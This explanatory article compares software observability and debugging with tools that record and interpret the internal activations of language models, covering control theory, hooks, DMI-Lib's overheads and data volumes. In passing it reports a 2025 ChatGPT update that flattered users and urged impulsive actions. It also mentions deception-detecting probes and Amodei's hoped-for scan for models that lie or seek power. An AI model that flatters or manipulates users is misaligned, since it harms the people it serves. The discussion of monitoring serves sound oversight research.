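# The software observability analogy for inspecting neural network internals

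## Observability in software and how the idea was carried over to neural networks

Observability is the degree to which someone can work out a system's internal state from the data it exposes. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. Software engineers adopted it in the 2010s for finding out what a running program is doing, and researchers who look inside neural networks have since borrowed it from them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training procedure, rather than from rules written by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers. Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its output, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that focuses on the individual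 steps of the computation.

Many tools for inspecting neural networks borrow terms from software engineering, such as "debugger", "trace", "dashboard" and "diff". The research lab Transluce, for example, presents its tool Monitor as an observability interface. The analogy is appealing because software engineers have spent decades inspecting systems too complex for one person to hold in mind. How far their methods carry over depends on what observability requires of a system, which control theorists and software engineers define differently.

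### Kalman's definition

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked what kind of information one needs to control a machine, and how much. He defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers one must know at a given moment to predict its later behavior. The outputs are the quantities one can measure directly, such as the speed on a car's speedometer. There are usually fewer outputs than state variables, so an engineer has to infer the rest. Kalman called a system completely observable if measuring its output over a finite time determines every state variable exactly.

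For linear systems there is a test. Let x be a list of n state variables, let the matrix A turn the state at one time step into the state at the next, and let the matrix C pick out what the instruments measure:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first reading is then C x(0), the next is CA x(0), the one after that CA² x(0), and so on. Every reading adds an equation about the unknown starting state. Stack C, CA and the further products up to CA^(n−1) on top of each other and the result is the observability matrix. If it has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent, the equations have exactly one solution and the state follows from the readings. If the rank is lower, some difference between states never shows up in any reading, and measuring for longer does not help, because all later rows merely repeat combinations of the earlier ones. (Kalman wrote his theorem with inverse powers,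 looking back from the present at past readings. For the invertible systems that he considered, the two versions agree.)

An object moving along a line at constant velocity has a state with two variables, position and velocity. At each step the velocity is added to the position and stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the instrument measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2, and two position readings are enough to calculate the velocity. Readings of 3 and then 5 mean that the object started at 3 with velocity 2. If the instrument is a speedometer instead, C and CA are both (0, 1) and the rank is 1. The speedometer shows 2 at every step whether the object started at 3 or at 3,000, so no number of readings can determine the position.

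*Observability*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, states that the rank condition is exact and needs no simulation. Engineers also have a graded version, a matrix called the observability Gramian, whose small eigenvalues mark the parts of the state that measurements barely determine. Nonlinear systems, which include neural networks, require harder mathematics than the simple rank test, and whether they are observable can depend on the path the system is on. Kalman paired observability with controllability, which is whether inputs can drive a system from any state to rest, and proved that a system is controllable exactly when its mathematical dual is observable.

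This theory doesn't address what the state variables mean. An engineer chose and named position and velocity when writing down the state, before the analysis began. The rank test only determines whether their values can be recovered.

### What software engineers made of the term

Programmers could look inside running programs long before they spoke of observability. According to its manual, the purpose of GDB, a widely used debugger, is to let a programmer see what goes on inside another program while it runs, or what it was doing when it crashed. The programmer can set a breakpoint to stop the program at a chosen line, print the value of a variable, ask for a backtrace (also called a stack trace), which lists the function calls that led to that point, and then step through the code one line at a time. Printing a variable by name depends on a symbol table, which links locations in the program's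 memory to names in its source code. Without the table, GDB can still display the bytes. Someone who prints "balance" knows what the resulting number represents because another programmer chose that name deliberately. This kind of meaning, which a part has because its maker intended and documented it, is designed semantics.

A debugger suits one program on one machine, and large web services outgrew it. According to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a handbook by Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, a single request may make 20 to 30 hops between services, and engineers could no longer step through the code once companies had split their big programs into many small ones. They came to rely on telemetry, the data a system sends out about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from the project behind a common standard for such data,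 describes the main kinds. A log is a time-stamped message. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A span records one timed operation and its details, and a trace links all the spans of one request. When a user loads a web page, the request may pass through a gateway, a back-end service and a database. Each step leaves a span, and the trace shows the spans in order so that an engineer can see how long each step took.

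Monitoring is the older way of using such data. Engineers think of the ways a system might fail, choose a metric for each, set a threshold, and wait for the alert. This works as long as failures resemble ones the engineers anticipated. When something new goes wrong, the metric that would explain it usually does not exist, and the engineer has to add it and wait for the fault to happen again. Majors and her co-authors reserve the word observability for the ability to explain any state a system gets into, including one nobody has seen before, without shipping new code. They describe monitoring as a way to handle known unknowns and observability as a way to handle unknown unknowns.

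To achieve this, they recommend recording one wide event for every request, with hundreds of fields such as user, host, software build, endpoint, and error code. Engineers can then combine the fields later. If payments time out, they can ask which application the failing requests came from, then which host, then which build, without anyone having predicted those questions. The most useful fields tend to have very many distinct values, as user IDs do, and metric systems handle such fields worst. This doesn't make monitoring obsolete. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability*, a chapter from another book, treats observability as a superset of monitoring and the two as complementary.

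The same distinction applies to tools for neural networks. A classifier that raises an alarm when a model's internal values match a pattern labelled "deception" is a monitoring tool, because a person specified the danger beforehand. Observability is harder, since it requires tools that help an engineer find out why a model gave a particular unexpected answer.

Some engineers dislike the borrowed word. Hacklines' *Observations on Observability*, an essay that grew out of a 2019 conference talk, argues that observability in control theory is a specific question answered by the rank of a matrix, while software teams use the term for whatever mix of logs, metrics and traces they collect. Software teams have also dropped controllability, the concept Kalman paired with observability. The essay proposes "visibility" or "discernibility" as more accurate names, and suggests that the profession probably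 adopted "observability" because it sounded legitimate. It also questions whether following individual requests scales, since nobody runs an oil refinery by tracking every hydrocarbon through it.

Majors and her co-authors concede much of this. They write that their version is far less mathematical and is about how people interact with complex systems. They themselves object to vendors who reduce observability to "three pillars" of metrics, logs and traces, though they acknowledge that they are vendors too. In *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026) still complain that hype and marketing budgets have oversimplified the term.

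The critics are right about the mathematics, since software engineers don't compute the rank of an observability matrix. But the software definition has its own practical test, which is whether an engineer can answer an unforeseen question with the data already available. It is useful to keep this test separate from Kalman's, because a neural network easily passes Kalman's but does badly on the engineers'.

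### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A model has dozens of layers in sequence, each with two parts.

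The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings over a mixture of information from them in those proportions. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Leaving out some details, it computes

h = f(W_in x)

and adds W_out h back to the residual stream. Here x is the vector that it reads, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned numbers, and f is a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values by zero. Each entry of h is a neuron. An activation is the value that a neuron takes on a particular token or, more broadly, any number that the network computes while it processes a particular input. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts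 again.

The learned numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, which dates from 2019 and is far smaller than current models, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so a single token produces 36,864 neuron activations and a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 37 million.

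Researchers often work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. The direction gives each activation a fixed weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present at a given token. A single neuron is the simplest case, where all the other neurons have zero weight.

### Full access to numbers without names

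Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it and record every activation. This measures every state variable directly, so in Kalman's terms C is the identity matrix. The first block of the observability matrix then already has rank n, and Kalman's condition holds trivially. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from a start-up that builds interpretability tools, makes the same point informally: weights, activations and attention patterns are all accessible, and whatever happens in the model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look".

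The difficulty is interpreting the state once it has been recovered. In the example of the moving object, finding the velocity was enough because everyone knew what velocity was. Someone who has copied 37 million activations out of GPT-2 has recovered the state perfectly but still cannot tell what any of the numbers represents.

People who use a closed model through a chat window or a paid interface see only text and sometimes the probabilities of tokens. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) use control theory to study how much can be inferred from such output. They define the model's state as the window of the last c tokens it reads. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one enters, so after c steps an observer of the output knows the entire window. If the starting prompt is also visible, the observer knows the state from the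 beginning. Liu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary language model is observable as long as all of its text is in view. It is no longer observable when the provider places a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions, ahead of the user's text, because different internal histories can then lead to the same visible words.

The result is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it because the state in the theorem consists of tokens, which the user could see anyway. Liu and colleagues reserve the phrase "mental state" for the activations, and someone who knows the full text can compute the activations only with the model's weights.

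### Networks as compiled programs

The most thorough version of the software comparison came before the talk of dashboards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a neural network with a compiled computer program. Olah is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the people who started mechanistic interpretability. Compiling translates the source code that people write into a binary, a long string of machine instructions, and usually loses the variable names. Reverse engineers try to work out what such a binary does. Olah matches reverse engineering with mechanistic interpretability piece by piece. The first two columns below are his, and the third gives the reason for each match.

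| Ordinary program | Neural network | What the match rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Both start from something that runs but comes without an explanation |
| Program binary | Parameters | Each is a finite description of behaviour over a vast range of inputs |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | The fixed machinery that carries out the instructions |
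| Program state or memory | Activations, the representation in a layer | Values that change as the computation runs |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | The unit to which an analyst hopes to attach a meaning |

Olah argues that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to learn what it does by trying them all. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are some 10^47 different texts of only ten tokens. Reverse engineers have the same problem with software, and they get around it by reading the code, which is long but finite. A model's parameters are also finite, but reading them requires knowing what the variables represent. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Similarly, a parameter describes how one activation affects a later one, so it is meaningless until someone understands both activations.

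A reverse engineer has to divide the memory into separate variables and then find out what each one represents. In ordinary programs the dividing is often easy because most bytes hold one thing, partly for programmers' convenience and partly because hardware handles tidy layouts efficiently. Olah sees a similar pressure in networks. The function f in the MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah says that finding parts one can understand independently is arguably "the central task" of the field. He expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

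Olah's essay is an informal note about intuitions and contains no measurements. It is also more modest than much of the later work. Its table compares a network to a stripped binary, whereas debuggers with symbol tables and dashboards with labeled charts are tools for people who still have the source code.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, and wrote up their call in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda was most surprised by how little of a program Yona tries to understand. Experts rarely aim to decompile the whole program. They form a guess about the one part that matters, look for evidence that would confirm or refute it, and examine only that part in detail, while beginners get lost in registers and memory addresses.

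Yona's example is a copy of Photoshop that rejects a wrong serial number with a pop-up window. Every pop-up has to be opened by calling a known system function, so he would put a breakpoint on each call to it, enter a bad serial number, see which breakpoint triggers, and read the call stack to find the code that checked the number. He also looks for motifs, patterns that occur only in particular settings. For example, a block of floating-point multiplication that the image-loading code calls is very probably decompressing the image.

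Neural network researchers use many of the same methods. They try to find the parts that matter for one task, start from inputs and outputs, and look for recurring patterns. Both fields distinguish static analysis, which studies the binary or the weights without running them, from dynamic analysis, which studies them as they run on chosen inputs. Nanda sketches a research programme along these lines, in which researchers train a small model to do one task, work out how it does it, extract a fingerprint of the mechanism, and scan a large model for that fingerprint. He calls a match non-rigorous evidence.

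The main difference between software and neural networks in the notes concerns representations. Software stores its inputs in standard ways. An image, for example, has a height, a width and a known compression format, and Yona can count on that before he opens the file. In a network, finding out how anything is represented is a large part of the work. Another difference, which Nanda does not list, follows from Yona's own advice. Yona tries to think like the programmer who wrote the code and asks which of several reasonable designs that person would have picked, but a trained network had no such programmer. All of this rests on one conversation with one expert, and Nanda says he does not know whether Yona's top-down style transfers.

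Goodfire moved the comparison from reverse engineering to everyday software development. Its essay opens with an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt off, but they had no way to diagnose the problem, and it became plain only through user complaints. Goodfire asks for equivalents of three standard software tools: a stack trace, to trace a bad answer back to the parts of the model and the training data behind it; a debugger's view of variables at runtime; and git diff, the command that lists which lines changed between two versions of a program. Comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed is called model diffing.

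The git comparison is loose. A programmer can read the few lines that differ between two versions of a program. Subtracting one model's weights from another's is just as easy, but retraining may change most of the weights slightly, leaving a list of differences that a programmer can't interpret. Goodfire's essay is openly a wish list. It calls the ability to understand, edit and debug a system "almost laughably basic" in software and largely missing for neural networks. The company also has a commercial interest in this vision and later built its own debugging tool, Silico.

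### Microscopes, brain scans and biology

Writers also use other comparisons, sometimes in the same text as the software one, and each sets different expectations. Comparing an interpretability tool to a debugger implies that a fault has a definite location and that an engineer who finds it can fix it. Goodfire also likens interpretability to the invention of the microscope, which mattered more for opening up a new science than for diagnosing particular illnesses. On that view, a tool can succeed by leading to discoveries, even if it never helps repair a chatbot.

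Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a medical analogy. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as a doctor follows a patient. He bet strongly that the field would develop such a scan within five to ten years. Someone who accepts this analogy will ask how often the scan misses problems or raises false alarms, which programmers seldom ask about a debugger. They will not insist on knowing what every part of the model does, since radiologists can find tumours without a complete theory of the brain.

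Researchers also compare neural networks to organisms because nobody designed the mechanisms inside them. Amodei writes that if a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it does so because a human programmed that in, whereas models are "grown more than they are built", like a plant or a colony of bacteria. A biologist expects messy mechanisms, rules with exceptions, and explanations at several levels at once. Goodfire accepts the comparison but points out that engineers have an advantage. Biologists depend on imperfect measurements of living tissue, while someone with a model's weights can read any value and repeat any experiment as often as the computing budget allows. The debugger metaphor is therefore accurate about access to a model's internals, but misleading when it also implies that someone designed the mechanisms found there.

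### The product called "LLM observability"

The term is also confusing because software companies already sell "LLM observability", most of which doesn't examine the inside of a model. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large companies, platforms such as LangSmith and Datadog's LLM Observability collect traces, evaluation results, token counts, response times and, in some set-ups, prompts and answers. A trace records which model ran, which program called it, which documents the program had retrieved beforehand, how long the call took and what it cost.

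All of these facts describe what happens outside the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard, defines the basic unit as a span that represents a client's call to a model. The call appears in the trace as a single span with a start and an end, however many billions of operations happen during it.

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that query and chart operational data for IT teams. Five of the agents log every model call and tool call they make as traces, so engineers can link a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call that produced it. If the error came from a model call, the traces don't show what happened inside the model. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists other gaps in this kind of monitoring. A model can give a wrong answer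 while returning the status code 200, which counts as healthy for a web service. An agent may read an outdated entry from its memory at step 3 and fail only at step 18. Spans also do not record which reasoning led to an output.

The market tends not to distinguish clearly between logging and explaining. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 the growing importance of explainable AI will push investment in LLM observability to 50% of generative AI deployments, up from 15%. This forecast is about spending, and a company can spend heavily on logging and still be unable to explain any of its model's answers.

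In *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), Twinkll Sisodia, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, divides the field into five layers, from the model's interior down to the hardware.

| Layer | What an operator watches | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model internals | Activations, attention patterns and other internal representations | Access to the inside of the model, and interpretability methods |
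| 2. Confidence and calibration | The model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right | In the research surveyed, a change to training |
| 3. Behavioural monitoring | Written reasoning, tool calls and outputs | Only the text and actions; a second model can do the watching |
| 4. Operational intelligence | Metrics, logs and traces from the surrounding infrastructure | Ordinary telemetry |
| 5. Infrastructure tracing | Timing of GPU operations, memory use, traffic between machines | Profiling of the hardware and the software that runs the model |

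The commercial platforms work mostly in layers 3 and 4. Only layer 1 corresponds to opening a program in a debugger. Sisodia rates layer 1 signals as the most faithful but also the hardest to get, because they require full access to the model and depend on its architecture. The survey covers only five research papers and includes Sisodia's own system in its comparison, so it is more useful as an overview of the methods than as evidence of which ones work.

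Its main criticism is that no existing system connects the layers. For example, a model may give an answer with low confidence because the question is hard, or because the graphics processors ran short of memory and discarded intermediate results that the model needed. The evidence for the first explanation is in layers 1 and 2 and the evidence for the second is in layer 5, usually in separate tools. A company that rents a closed model cannot collect the layer 1 evidence with any observability product, because the activations exist only on the provider's machines.

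## Recording a model's internal values while it runs

Programs produce no telemetry until a programmer adds code for it, which is called instrumentation. A programmer can write each log line by hand, but often a library wraps an existing function, such as one that queries a database, in another function without changing the original code. The wrapper records the time, calls the original function, records the time again and sends a span.

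A close counterpart in neural networks is the hook, a point in a model's computation where extra code copies or changes an activation during the forward pass (the run through all the layers that produces the next token). Researchers mostly write models in PyTorch, a Python library in which a network consists of nested modules, such as an MLP inside a layer. A researcher can attach a function to any module with one call, and PyTorch then runs that function on the module's input or output whenever the module runs. To record an MLP's neurons, the researcher hooks the module that applies W_out and copies its input. These hooks can't capture values that are never a module's input or output.

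NNsight is a Python library that makes hooks easier to write. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows an experiment on three neurons that takes six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. The researcher writes ordinary Python as if the internal values were already available and marks the ones to save. NNsight turns this code into an intervention graph, a description of what to read or change and where, and runs it together with the model.

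Since the graph is just data, the researcher can also send it to another computer. NDIF, the accompanying service, keeps large models loaded and runs many users' experiments on the same copy. Few research groups could host such models themselves, because a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test.

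### Hooks in a production engine

Companies run their models on inference engines such as vLLM, which process many users' requests in batches. Two of the methods that make these engines fast interfere with hooks. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU takes time to launch each one. The engine therefore records the series of launches once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it. A Python hook runs on the CPU in the middle of the series, so the engine has to go back to launching kernels one by one. Engines also fuse several operations into one kernel, so intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory, where a hook could copy them.

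Several engines and plug-ins have their own ways to extract activations, but most limit what a researcher can read in exchange for speed or convenience. The Hugging Face Transformers library returns a fixed set of attention weights, output scores and hidden states, which are the residual stream vectors between layers. vLLM has been able to extract hidden states since version 0.18.0. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) explains that the engine could already pass hidden states to a draft model, a small model that predicts the next tokens to speed up generation. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that only stores the hidden states it receives. It saves them for prompt tokens but not for answer tokens, and its first version pauses inference while it writes to disk.

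vLLM-Lens, a plug-in, is fast even on models spread over several machines, but users have to edit its source code to add further hooks. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that eight hook locations within a layer were enough for all of them. Their system builds the hooks into the CUDA graph and can switch them on for one request and off for the next.

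### DMI-Lib step by step

DMI-Lib, which a group at the University of Maryland released in May 2026, is meant to record any internal value without slowing the model much. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe how a recorded value travels from the model to a database:

1. A developer adds a hook point to the model's code, which takes two lines. It can sit in the middle of a module, and it runs on the GPU without calling Python, so it can be part of a CUDA graph.
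2. When the computation reaches the hook point, the GPU copies the activations into a ring buffer, a reserved block of its memory that starts again at the beginning once it is full. The model continues at once. A second, smaller ring holds a note of where each copy is and whether it is complete.
3. A separate thread on the host, the computer that contains the GPU, keeps checking these notes. When enough copies are ready, it transfers them in a batch while the GPU works on the next layers.
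4. The copies arrive as bare bytes. The host already has a list of the hooks that were due to fire, in order, with the requests and tokens that each one covers. It matches the first copy to the first entry, and so on, and then cuts the data up by request.
5. The labelled pieces go into a database, where researchers can look them up.

In a web service, an identifier normally travels with the request from one program to the next. DMI-Lib instead keeps the labels on the host, because handling them on the GPU would interrupt the model.

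If hooks keep producing data faster than the link to the host can carry it, the buffer eventually fills up, and a larger buffer only delays this. Users can reduce the data by disabling some hooks before a run, which removes those hooks from the computation entirely. If the buffer still fills up, the model waits by default so that the record stays complete. DMI-Lib can instead drop some requests from the record, though the model still answers them. It can drop the newest requests, because the older ones are closer to a finished record, or give priority to requests that match a pattern, such as prompts that start with certain text.

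### What recording costs

Yu and colleagues measured the overhead by running the same models with and without recording. Their main test used an H100 GPU, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, real chatbot conversations and seven hooks per layer (224 to 280 per model). In their other tests, they distinguished prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, from decoding, in which it generates an answer one token at a time.

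| Test | DMI-Lib | PyTorch hooks | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hooks per layer, average | 3.6% | 46.9% | 62.3% |
| Seven hooks per layer, range | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% | 54.1–71.2% |
| One prefill step, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 1.4% | 114.4% | no figure |
| One decoding step, same model | 5.1% | 116.7% | no figure |
| Prefill only, all 325 hooks | 575–726% | 807% | no figure |

Most of DMI-Lib's advantage comes from not interfering with the model's computation. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ring buffer with Python callbacks, the overhead of a decoding step rose from 5% to 64%. About 95% of that was slower computation, and the rest was time spent moving data.

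With all 325 hooks on (the last row of the table), a run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal, hardly better than with PyTorch hooks. A small set of hooks in the same kind of test added 13% to 32% overhead. In one overloaded run, leaving some requests out of the record cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

These tests stored the data in the host's memory. In a separate test, writing it to a database on disk added about 5% to the running time. The system needs little GPU memory. With a 2 GB buffer, the largest batch that fit on the GPU fell from 183 requests to 180, or from 124 to 116 when the model was compiled for speed.

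Yu and colleagues also tested a live vLLM server, recording only the hidden states of each layer. The overhead averaged about 6%. At low to moderate load, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0. In the same test, users of vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token instead of 12 to 34. The test used an early version of vLLM Hook that prevented the engine from replaying CUDA graphs. Ko, Fang and colleagues released a version in November that keeps the graphs. Their paper, *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), describes its decoding overhead as small but gives no number. The gap between the two tools may therefore have narrowed considerably.

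All of DMI-Lib's figures come from its own developers. DMI, the project behind it, is still a research preview that supports only a few model families.

### How much data a model produces

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. At two bytes per activation, recording all of them takes about 0.92 MB per token. A token is about four bytes as text, so the recording is more than 200,000 times as large as the text.

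Conversations in one of the collections that Yu and colleagues used average 211 tokens of prompt and 549 of answer. A server that handles 16 such requests a second processes 12,160 tokens and produces 11 GB of neuron activations each second. An H100 can send up to about 64 GB a second to its host over PCIe, the standard connection between the two, so it can transfer the activations fast enough. Storing them is harder, because 11 GB a second adds up to almost a petabyte a day from a single GPU. The live test above involved much less data. Hidden states in this model take up about 0.26 MB per token, less than a third of the volume of the neuron activations.

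Prefill produces data faster because the model processes many tokens at once. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a benchmark by DMI's developers, reports 23,995 prompt tokens a second for Qwen3-4B on an A100, an older GPU. At that rate, the neuron values of a model like Llama-3.1-8B would take up 22 GB a second, about two thirds of the A100's link, which carries at most 32 GB a second.

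Attention produces even more data, because every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) gives each token a score for every token before it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens produces about 66 GB of scores. The run with all 325 hooks included attention patterns, which helps explain why it overwhelmed the link.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the ProjectDMX benchmark. DMI recorded about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in feature, yet at the largest batch size it slowed prefill by only 2.7%, while vLLM's feature slowed it by 41.7%. Qwen3-4B's hidden states take up 0.19 MB per token. Thirteen times that, at 23,995 tokens a second, is 59 GB a second, nearly twice what the A100's link can carry. Some of the data was probably still on the GPU when the timing stopped, so the benchmark is weak evidence that DMI could sustain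 this rate.

### When measuring changes the result

The probe effect is a change in a system caused by measuring it. Programmers encounter it in bugs that depend on timing. For example, two threads may collide only when one runs slightly early, and adding a print statement to find the bug can delay that thread enough to prevent the collision.

In a neural network, a hook can change the result through rounding. Models usually store activations in bf16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits, which rounds 1.003 to 1. A fused kernel can keep its intermediate results in a more precise 32-bit format. If a hook sits between two operations that the engine would otherwise fuse, the engine has to store the intermediate value and rounds it to bf16.

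Yu and colleagues tested which hooks change the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, when it runs on vLLM. The output stayed identical to the last bit with hooks on the MLP's input, neurons and output, on the attention layer's output, and on the final scores for the next token. Hooks on queries and keys, the vectors that a model compares to compute attention scores, changed the output in bf16. In 32-bit precision, none of the hooks that worked changed the output.

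A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses, and because the model builds on its own output, everything after that token may differ too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the attention software instead of adding hooks. Qwen3-8B answered 256 school mathematics problems with each of two attention libraries, always choosing the most probable token. The text differed between the libraries on 55% of the problems, compared with under 1% when the same library ran twice. Accuracy was 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other. GeometricAGI (2026) replaced a single normalization kernel in Qwen3-0.6B and also found shifts in the hidden states and output probabilities.

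### Recovering attention scores

No hook can record attention scores under FlashAttention, the fused method that most engines use. It works through the scores in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the result and discards the scores, so the full table never exists in memory. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, put the size of that table at about a gigabyte for one layer with 32 heads and 4,000 tokens. A researcher who wants the scores can switch to an older method that writes out the whole table, as Yu and colleagues did. But replacing the attention software is the same kind of change that altered more than half of Qwen3-8B's answers, so the recorded run may differ from the production run.

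The alternative is to modify the fused kernel. Blum and colleagues' version exports only the scores above a chosen threshold. Volodichev and colleagues compute summary statistics inside or right after the FlashAttention pass, such as the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, this makes a forward pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. These statistics are also far more accurate than those computed from the full table, whose entries have already been rounded to bf16. vLLM Hook instead saves queries and keys, then recomputes the scores of selected heads afterwards.

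Summary statistics have the same limit as the metrics of software monitoring, since they can't answer a later question that needs the individual scores.

### Keeping the data or computing it again

Large web services usually keep only a sample of their traces. Some pick requests at random. Others hold every trace until the request finishes, then keep the slow or failed ones, which engineers most want to see. Holding all of a model's activations until each request finishes would take an enormous amount of memory, and DMI-Lib has to choose which requests to drop before their answers are complete.

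Research datasets run into the same problem on a smaller scale. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a study whose record took up 2,022 GB, even though most of the material was stored only as averages. The study kept neuron activations for individual prompts only in a subset, which took 147 GB instead of 890 GB. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares methods for detecting false answers. On one set of trivia questions, one method's default settings required more than 500 GB of stored activations, while another method stored none and recomputed what it needed.

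A language model's activations depend almost entirely on its weights and the text, so an operator can save the text, at a few bytes per token, and recompute the activations after a complaint. Ordinary programs rarely allow this. Replaying a failed payment, for example, would require the database, the clock and other users' requests to be as they were at the time. Recomputing also gets around the limit of vLLM's built-in feature, because the whole conversation, including the answer, can be submitted as a prompt. The engineer can choose the hooks after the failure, once it is clear what to look for, and in this respect neural networks meet the software definition of observability better than most software does.

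Rerunning a model does not always reproduce the original run exactly. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), Qwen3-4B gave identical scores whenever the same batch ran again, but processing questions eight at a time instead of one at a time shifted the scores slightly and changed up to six of 225 answers. An operator who reruns one conversation alone may therefore fail to reproduce an error that occurred in a full batch, and in that case needs a recording of the original run.

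### Complete records without meaning

Each record DMI-Lib exports contains the activations, the request, the tokens, the name of the hook and the format of the numbers. These labels identify an activation's location, such as a certain neuron in layer 17 at the 212th token, but unlike a web service's error codes, activations don't have meanings that engineers assigned to them. Probes, the small classifiers that monitor deployed models, can take the activations as input, but someone first has to train them to detect a particular property.

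To demonstrate DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a sentence in which John and Mary are at the office and John gives a notebook to someone, and the model correctly continued with "Mary". DMI-Lib recorded the attention of all 448 heads in one pass. In the recording, they found one head in which a repeated name attends to its first occurrence, and another in which every token attends to the first word. They could recognise these patterns because earlier researchers had described them. The database held equally detailed attention scores for the other 446 heads, but nothing to indicate what those heads were doing.

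## Why a model's parts have no given meaning

### What a debugger takes for granted

Suppose a program's memory contains the four hexadecimal bytes 41, 42, 43 and 44. They spell ABCD if read as text. With the first byte as the most significant, they are 1,094,861,636 if read as a whole number and about 12.14 if read as a floating-point number. Nothing in the bytes shows which reading is right. A debugger prints the correct one because the programmer gave the variable a name and a type, such as text or whole number.

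Programmers also decide which part of a program can use a variable, which is called the variable's scope. If only one function can use a variable, someone who finds a wrong value in it has to check only that function. Modules limit access to larger pieces of a program in the same way. A payments module, for example, gives other programmers a few documented functions and hides the rest. Compilers enforce many of these decisions. They reject code that uses a variable outside its scope and, in many languages, code that adds a date to a customer's name.

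On request, the compiler saves this information as debug symbols. They link names to memory locations, which GDB needs, and also link each machine instruction to a line of source code. A variable's location can change while the program runs. A processor has only a few dozen registers, its fastest storage slots, so the same register may hold a loop counter and then a price. The debug symbols list which variable is in which register at each instruction, so this sharing rarely causes confusion.

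Reverse engineers have to work without debug symbols. Olah points out that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses it. If a program multiplies a number by 0.2 and prints the result next to the word "VAT", the number is a price, whatever the programmer called it. Reverse engineers can also ask what a sensible programmer would have done, as Yona does.

In a neural network, the only evidence of what a part means is how the network uses it. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on the training text. The error depends only on the predicted tokens, so training doesn't assign roles to neurons. Neurons may still end up with roles, but nobody wrote them down, and a network's activations may not even divide into separate variables. Olah writes that a program written as one giant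 function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory has no coherent variables seems "terrifying".

### Rotating the residual stream

A researcher looking for roles must first decide which numbers to examine. The entries of the residual stream are a poor choice, though an obvious one.

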